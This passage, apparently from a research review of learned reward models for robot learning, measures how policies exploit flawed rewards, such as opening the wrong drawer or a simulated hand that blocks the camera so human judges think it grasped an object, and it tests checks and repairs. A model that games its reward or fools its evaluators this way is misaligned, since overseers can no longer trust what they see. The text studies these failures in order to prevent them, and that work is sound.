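| First | Nearly red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
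| Second | Nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the third arrangement, Robometer distinguished the blue decoy from the target more easily. Averaged over both decoys, it gave higher rewards for the target's position, and the policy learned to choose the same position for both. A reward for stacking the right cube eliminated wrong-object stacks in all three arrangements.

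By the same reasoning, one can check a reward model before training by running the starting policy, sorting its attempts by outcome, scoring them with the reward model, and comparing the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the outcomes they compete with. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies in *CriticHack*, and in seven of them it was run before training. It also flagged Robometer on videos from the physical arm, where wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

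Nine correct answers are impressive, but they cover only two tasks, and all but one concern a version of Robometer's reward. The check also works only for failures that someone has thought to count and that the starting policy already makes often enough to score.

### Removing the reward for moving the wrong object

After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues restored the recorded scene, returned every object the instruction did not name to its initial position, and rendered the video frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, that drawer appeared as it had at the start, so the attempt received a low score. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

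This repair needs no outcome labels. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, the repair eliminated them, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, drawer policies trained with the repair had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original Robometer reward.

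In one control, rendering the frames again without moving any objects back did not fix the problem, so the improvement came from the reset. A second control used a simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, and success fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. The rule would have denied reward to 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, because each had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

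The repair needs a simulator that can move objects back, so it can't correct a reward computed directly from a real camera. It would also hide some damage. If the robot put the right mug on the coaster but knocked over a glass on the way, the new frames would show the glass standing upright.

### Synthetic and real failures

RoboReward and Robometer were both trained on videos with mismatched instructions, but neither could tell the drawers apart. This is likely because many of those mismatches are much easier to detect. For example, a model can distinguish putting a pepper in a pot from cleaning the pot without working out which of two similar objects the instruction means. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene.

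The evidence on synthetic failures in general is mixed. Training RoboReward's smaller model without them raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a five-point scale. However, the two methods that produced the training failures also produced every failure in the test set outside RoboArena. On RoboArena's real attempts, the error was 0.81 with synthetic failures and 0.80 without them.

Robometer's tests are more informative because they use real attempts in scenes that were not in its training data. Liang and colleagues measured how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (perfect). A model trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding recorded failures raised it to 0.64. Removing the backwards videos from the full training data lowered it to 0.48, so synthetic and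 recorded failures both helped, at least with ranking.

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models need far more real failures, which laboratories usually discard. They tested three other reward models on pairs of RoboArena attempts that people had scored. The models picked the better attempt in 72% to 77% of pairs for simple pick-and-place tasks but only 52% to 62% for tool use; guessing would give 50%. In a separate example, all three models gave high rewards to a robot that lifted a lid but hit a bowl it had been instructed to avoid.

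The researchers then gave one of the models examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a reward for each moment of the failed attempts brought gains of about 10% even on pouring and tool use. Because the examples came from the same tasks as the test, the results are stronger evidence for collecting failures from the task at hand than for building a huge general collection. Tian and colleagues did not test RoboReward or Robometer.

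### What the wrong-drawer results imply for refitting

None of these experiments refits the reward model during policy training. The closest any comes to this is a control in *CriticHack* that uses a small success classifier trained on 384 drawer attempts, each labelled from the simulator's record. Policies from earlier development runs, including some trained against learned rewards, produced 288 of the attempts. The researchers froze the classifier before the reported training runs.

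They tested it with a second starting policy, which had already trained against RoboReward and Robometer. The changes are again in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

A few hundred correct labels for one task thus gave a better reward than a general model trained on a million recordings, and combining the two brought no detectable benefit. This supports the correction loop's premise that a reward model should learn from the situations policies reach. The result doesn't show how much the policies' own attempts contributed, because the researchers did not train a classifier on the other 96 attempts alone. The classifier also used different cameras from Robometer, and all its labels were correct, whereas some policy-generated negatives are mislabeled.

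A large reward model can also learn from new failures. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on a collection of 11,000 successful and failed attempts, and its ranking score on that collection rose from 0.44 to 0.80. Updating only a small set of added weights, which requires one graphics processor, raised the score to 0.79. But they made this correction once, with far more examples than a person could label during a normal training run.

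Success queries that pick the highest-scoring images would probably show a person wrong-object failures quickly. Nobody answered queries in *CriticHack*, but among nearly 21,000 attempts by the second starting policy and its successors, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. The person would need to see the first image as well as the last, because the upper drawer was already partly open at the start.

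A rising success rate would not reveal the problem, so someone who tracked only success in the main experiment would have had little reason to inspect the reward.

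## What the labels cost in human time, and whether a model can give them

Showing a person the highest-scoring attempts would expose many of these errors. Answering the questions takes minutes or a few hours, but on a real robot, watching the arm and putting objects back can take much longer. A vision-language model can answer instead, and robots have learned from its answers, but no study discussed here tests whether such a model detects the errors a policy exploits.

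### What each study asked of people

The table compares only human and robot effort, not success rates. "Calculated" marks figures worked out from the number of steps and the time per step.

| Study | Examples before training | Answers during training | Share of experience labelled | Robot time | Person present throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, mug | 80 success images | 25 | 0.4% | about 1.5 hours | Not reported |
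| Same, cloth | 80 success images | 50 | 0.2% | about 4 hours | Not reported |
| Same, book | 80 success images | 75 | 0.4% | about 3 hours | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | about 1,200 images, 20 demonstrations | None about the reward | None | 45 minutes | Yes |
| *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (SiLRI) | 20 demonstrations; classifier images not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 40 to 65 minutes | Yes |
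| Zhang and colleagues (EvoHIL) | 20 to 30 demonstrations; classifier images not reported | Not reported | Not reported | about 1.1 and 2.8 hours on two tasks (calculated) | Yes |
| *SPEAR*, real robot | None | 500 to 720, all from a model | about 8% (calculated) | about 4 to 5.6 hours (calculated) | Yes, to reset objects |
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | None | 700 | Under 1% | Simulated | No |
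| Lee and colleagues, human answers | None | 50 to 200 | Not reported | Simulated | No; one hour at most |

The percentage of experience labelled is a poor guide to how much human time the labelling takes. One percent of ten million simulated steps is 100,000 steps, while 0.4% of the steps in the mug task is 25 images. The biggest gap in the table is for SiLRI and EvoHIL, whose operators correct or confirm rewards as the robot works. Neither paper says how often they do so.

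### Estimating the human time

A simple formula covers all of these cases:

human time = preparation + queries × seconds per answer + supervision

Supervision is the time a person has to spend with the robot. Answers given during that time add nothing to the total.

The cloth task has 50 success queries, which take about 4 minutes to answer at an assumed 5 seconds each. Preparing the 80 success photographs takes another 13 minutes if each takes 10 seconds, so the photographs take longer than the queries. But the queries arrive about every five minutes for four hours. Someone who can answer them on a phone spends 17 minutes in all, plus any time lost to the interruptions, while someone who has to stay beside the robot spends more than four hours, less than 2% of it answering. Singh and colleagues call about 50 queries per run "still non-trivial", which makes more sense as a description of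 50 interruptions than of 4 minutes of work.

Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE at most 1,400 preference queries for walking and running. If a person watches two one-second clips in turn and thinks for 5 seconds, each answer takes 7 seconds and the whole set takes 2.7 hours. At the 3 to 5 seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed, the set would take 1.2 to 1.9 hours. The person can answer in batches, away from the robot, and a simulator needs no supervision.

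### When supervision costs more than the labels

*SPEAR* shows that having a model answer the questions saves little human time when a person still has to reset the task. In its real-robot experiments, a Mobile ALOHA robot learned to open a drawer over 18,200 steps of about a second each. Each attempt lasted 50 steps, followed by a five-second pause, and a person put the drawer back every time. Training therefore took 364 resets and about 5.6 hours, not counting the time the model took to answer.

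The model answered all 720 preference queries, which would have taken a person an hour at 5 seconds each. But a person was already there to reset the drawer, and could have answered the queries, which average two per attempt, in about 10 of the 50 seconds between resets. Automating the reset, for example with a spring that closed the drawer, would have saved more human time than the model did.

Supervision becomes less demanding as the policy improves. In Xu and colleagues' bin-closing task, the operator's corrections eventually averaged fewer than six steps, or about 0.6 seconds at ten steps per second. The operator still had to keep watching to know when to step in.

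The operator also has to judge when to step in. SiLRI found that stepping in at every small mistake made the policy too dependent on help. In its written procedure, the operator steers the first three to five attempts completely, then lets the robot explore after a serious deviation. If the robot deviates seriously twice at the same point, the operator steps in earlier on the next attempt. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

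Shortening training can therefore save more human time than asking fewer questions. If each of SiLRI's 20 demonstrations takes 30 seconds, they add 10 minutes to a 40-minute run, for a total of 50 minutes of a person's time. The mug task needed only 25 answers, but would take 90 minutes of a person's time if someone had to stay for the whole run. The tasks and robots differ, so this comparison only illustrates how to count human time.

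### Late, ambiguous and inconsistent answers

EvoHIL counts an image as a failure unless the operator confirms it as a success, so even a short delay produces wrong labels. If the operator takes half a second to notice a success and press the button, then at ten images per second, about five images of success will already be labeled as failures.

By the earlier formula for missed confirmations, those five images in an 80-image attempt would lower an ideal classifier's score for success to 0.76, well below EvoHIL's threshold. The effect is smaller when failed attempts are longer, and the classifier may end an attempt before the operator reacts. Zhang and colleagues do not report how late the confirmations came. Discarding the images from the last second before each confirmation would remove most of these errors.

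Other pairs of images are ambiguous even without time pressure. In one image the gripper may be closer to the drawer handle, while in the other the drawer is slightly further open. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes this problem and has its scripted teacher rank the image in which the object is closer to its goal higher, considering the gripper's distance from the handle only if the object is in the same state in both. People could follow the same rule, which would remove one source of disagreement. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors only a one- or two-sentence description of each task, but let them call two clips equally good or impossible to compare.

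How often people disagree about real robot images is largely unknown. None of the real-robot studies in the table reports having two people label the same images. The best available figure is the nearly 40% disagreement over Cheng and colleagues' simulated backflips, but people should agree much more easily on whether a mug is on a coaster than on what makes a good backflip.

The SiLRI paper compares a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block. The skilled operator took 99 steps on average to finish it, and the unskilled one took 125. SiLRI's success rate in the last ten minutes of training averaged around 74% across the two runs. This suggests that the method tolerates clumsy steering, although there was only one run per operator. The comparison did not measure how accurately either person corrected the rewards.

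### When every viewer makes the same mistake

Some errors come from what the camera shows. In the best-known example, which OpenAI reported in 2017 alongside Christiano and colleagues' paper, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object, and the people judging the clips rewarded it. The policy exploited an error in human judgement, as it might exploit an error in a classifier.

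Such an error does more harm than occasional carelessness. Suppose people compare real grasps with false ones and give the wrong answer a share w of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability of preferring the real grasp is 1 − w. The total reward of the real grasp then exceeds that of the false one by

log((1 − w) / w)

If 10% of answers are wrong, the real grasp's reward is 2.2 higher than the false grasp's, and if 40% are wrong, it is 0.4 higher. If the illusion fools people 90% of the time, the false grasp's reward is 2.2 higher, and the policy learns the false grasp. Collecting more answers only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Allowing for random mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't help either, because these mistakes aren't random. A second camera at the side would help by showing the gap between the hand and the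 object.

The average error rate can hide this problem. If false grasps appear in 5% of the comparisons, and people judge 90% of those wrongly but all the others correctly, the average error rate is only 4.5%.

### Protecting the policy from wrong labels

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* measures how wrong labels affect learning. The researchers replaced the vision-language model with a scripted teacher whose answers were correct a fixed share of the time. More accurate answers generally led to faster learning. When fewer than half the answers were correct, the learned signal pointed away from the goal. Even when every answer was wrong, the policy still learned the task, and it learned faster than with no preference signal.

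The method withstands wrong answers because it uses them only for guidance and keeps the task's true success signal as the main reward. From the preferences it learns a value Φ for each state, and a move from state s to state s′ earns the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole rollout, the discounted bonuses cancel except for the values Φ of the first and last states. If the final value is set to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot does, where s₀ is the starting state. Wrong preferences can therefore slow learning or mislead the policy for a while, but they don't change which policy is best.

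This protection depends on a correct success signal, which a camera-trained robot usually lacks. If a flawed classifier supplies that signal, the robot still earns reward for hovering over the coaster. The method is most useful where a cheap sensor, such as a switch behind a drawer, can detect success, and preferences are needed only to guide the robot toward success.

### How a vision-language model came to answer the questions

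*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the person in PEBBLE's loop with a vision-language model such as GPT-4V or Gemini. The user writes one sentence describing the goal. The software picks two images at random from the policy's experience and asks the model to describe each and compare how well they achieve the goal. A second request turns that text into a label: first image better, second image better, or no clear difference. The software discards pairs with no clear difference and trains the reward model on the rest in the usual way.

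The method learned rewards for seven simulated tasks, including folding a cloth and straightening a rope. It did better than asking the model to score each image from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave more correct than incorrect labels on every task. But comparing single images works only when one image is enough to judge progress, so the model would have the same trouble as a person in judging an image of a mug held just above a coaster.

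Two studies tested Gemini's labels on a real Sawyer arm. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Gemini rated recordings individually instead of comparing them. The recordings were 50 human demonstrations per task, and the ratings trained a reward model for sweeping a bowl, opening a drawer and picking up a banana. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on Gemini's preferences. Some of these labels are likely to be wrong, so the method uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to keep the policy from fitting the errors too closely.

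Both studies suggest that a model's answers contain useful information about real camera images. However, their policies were trained on fixed recordings, so they could not try new behaviour and learn to exploit Gemini's errors.

### How accurate the model's answers are

*SPEAR*, from October 2026, gives the most detailed figures. It showed five vision-language models pairs of frames from a single demonstration of each task and asked which frame showed more progress. The instructions encouraged the models to decline when unsure. The table averages the results over the tasks with data, four for the smaller gaps but only two for the largest.

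| Frames between the two images | Model declined to answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6 to 10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11 to 20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21 to 30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

Overall, the models were right 92.3% of the time when they answered. They were unreliable on nearly identical images, but usually abstained on those.

The model's answers also depend on how the question is asked. *SPEAR* found that, with the instructions from *RL-VLM-F*, the order of the images influenced the answer, often in favour of the later one, and the model mixed up details of the two. Having it analyse each image separately before comparing them greatly reduced both problems.

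These accuracy figures measure only whether the model could distinguish early progress from late progress, because both frames in each pair came from the same successful demonstration. The test included no false grasps, no arm hovering over a coaster and no wrong drawer, so a model could score 100% and still accept every failure that a policy had learned to exploit.

### What the answers do for the policy

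In *SPEAR*'s simulations, policies trained on a model's answers succeeded in 88.9% of attempts on average over six tasks, compared with 65.1% for *RL-VLM-F*. Both methods used the same vision-language model, with five runs per task. PEBBLE reached 51.4%, although its scripted teacher always answered correctly. This shows that correct answers aren't enough if the questions or the exploration are poor. Because PEBBLE chose its questions differently, the comparison can't tell us whether the model's answers were better than correct ones.

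Much of *SPEAR*'s gain comes from choosing pairs that the model can answer. A small network predicts the chance that the model will answer, and the software multiplies this by how informative the answer should be for the reward model. In a test on the drawer task, where a program imitated the models' errors and refusals, choosing questions at random led to 14.0% success. Choosing only the most informative questions gave 21.0%, choosing only the most answerable gave 69.7%, and combining the two gave 80.7%.

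A model can also be slow to answer. To reach 30% success at opening the drawer, *SPEAR* needed 960 queries at about 31 seconds each, or 8.4 hours of computing. A person taking 5 seconds per answer would have finished in 80 minutes. On the real robot, the researchers used a much smaller model but don't report its speed. They report that the policies converged on all three tasks, but they don't give success rates or compare the model's answers with a person's.

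### Whether the labeller shares the reward model's errors

A reward model may give wrong rewards even when it was trained on correct answers, for example by rewarding the gripper for being near the coaster. New correct answers can fix this, whether a person or a model gives them. If the answers themselves are wrong, asking the same labeller again will usually repeat the error. In *RL-VLM-F*, the reward model learns only from the vision-language model's answers, so a consistent mistake in those answers becomes part of the reward.

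A separate labeller corrects more of the reward model's errors when the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose a reward model wrongly accepts 20 of 100 failures, and a labeller wrongly accepts 10 of the same 100. If their errors are unrelated, the labeller will also accept about two of the 20. If all ten of the labeller's errors are among the 20, it will accept ten of them. The labeller is 90% accurate on these failures either way, but in the second case the policy has about five times as many uncorrected errors to exploit.

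No study here measures this overlap directly. The closest evidence is that Robometer and RoboReward, which are built on vision-language models, both scored opening the wrong drawer about as highly as opening the right one. Another vision-language model asked to check them might make the same mistake. But it might not, because it would compare images against an instruction instead of giving a single score, and *SPEAR*'s results show that the form of the question changes the errors.

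*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses a small model to label most pairs of clips and sends the uncertain pairs to a person or a larger model. This saves effort on ordinary comparisons, but the errors a policy exploits are often ones the small model makes with confidence, so those pairs never reach the person. Also sending the person some of the highest-scoring attempts would cover that gap.

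To measure the overlap, a person and the vision-language model could each label the 100 attempts that the reward model scores highest, which would take the person about 8 minutes at 5 seconds per attempt. We could then calculate the share of the failures found by the person that the vision-language model accepts. If the person finds 60 failures and the vision-language model rejects them all, its true rate of accepting such failures is probably below 5%. The check would need repeating as the policy changes, because later policies may fail in ways that the first 100 attempts didn't include.
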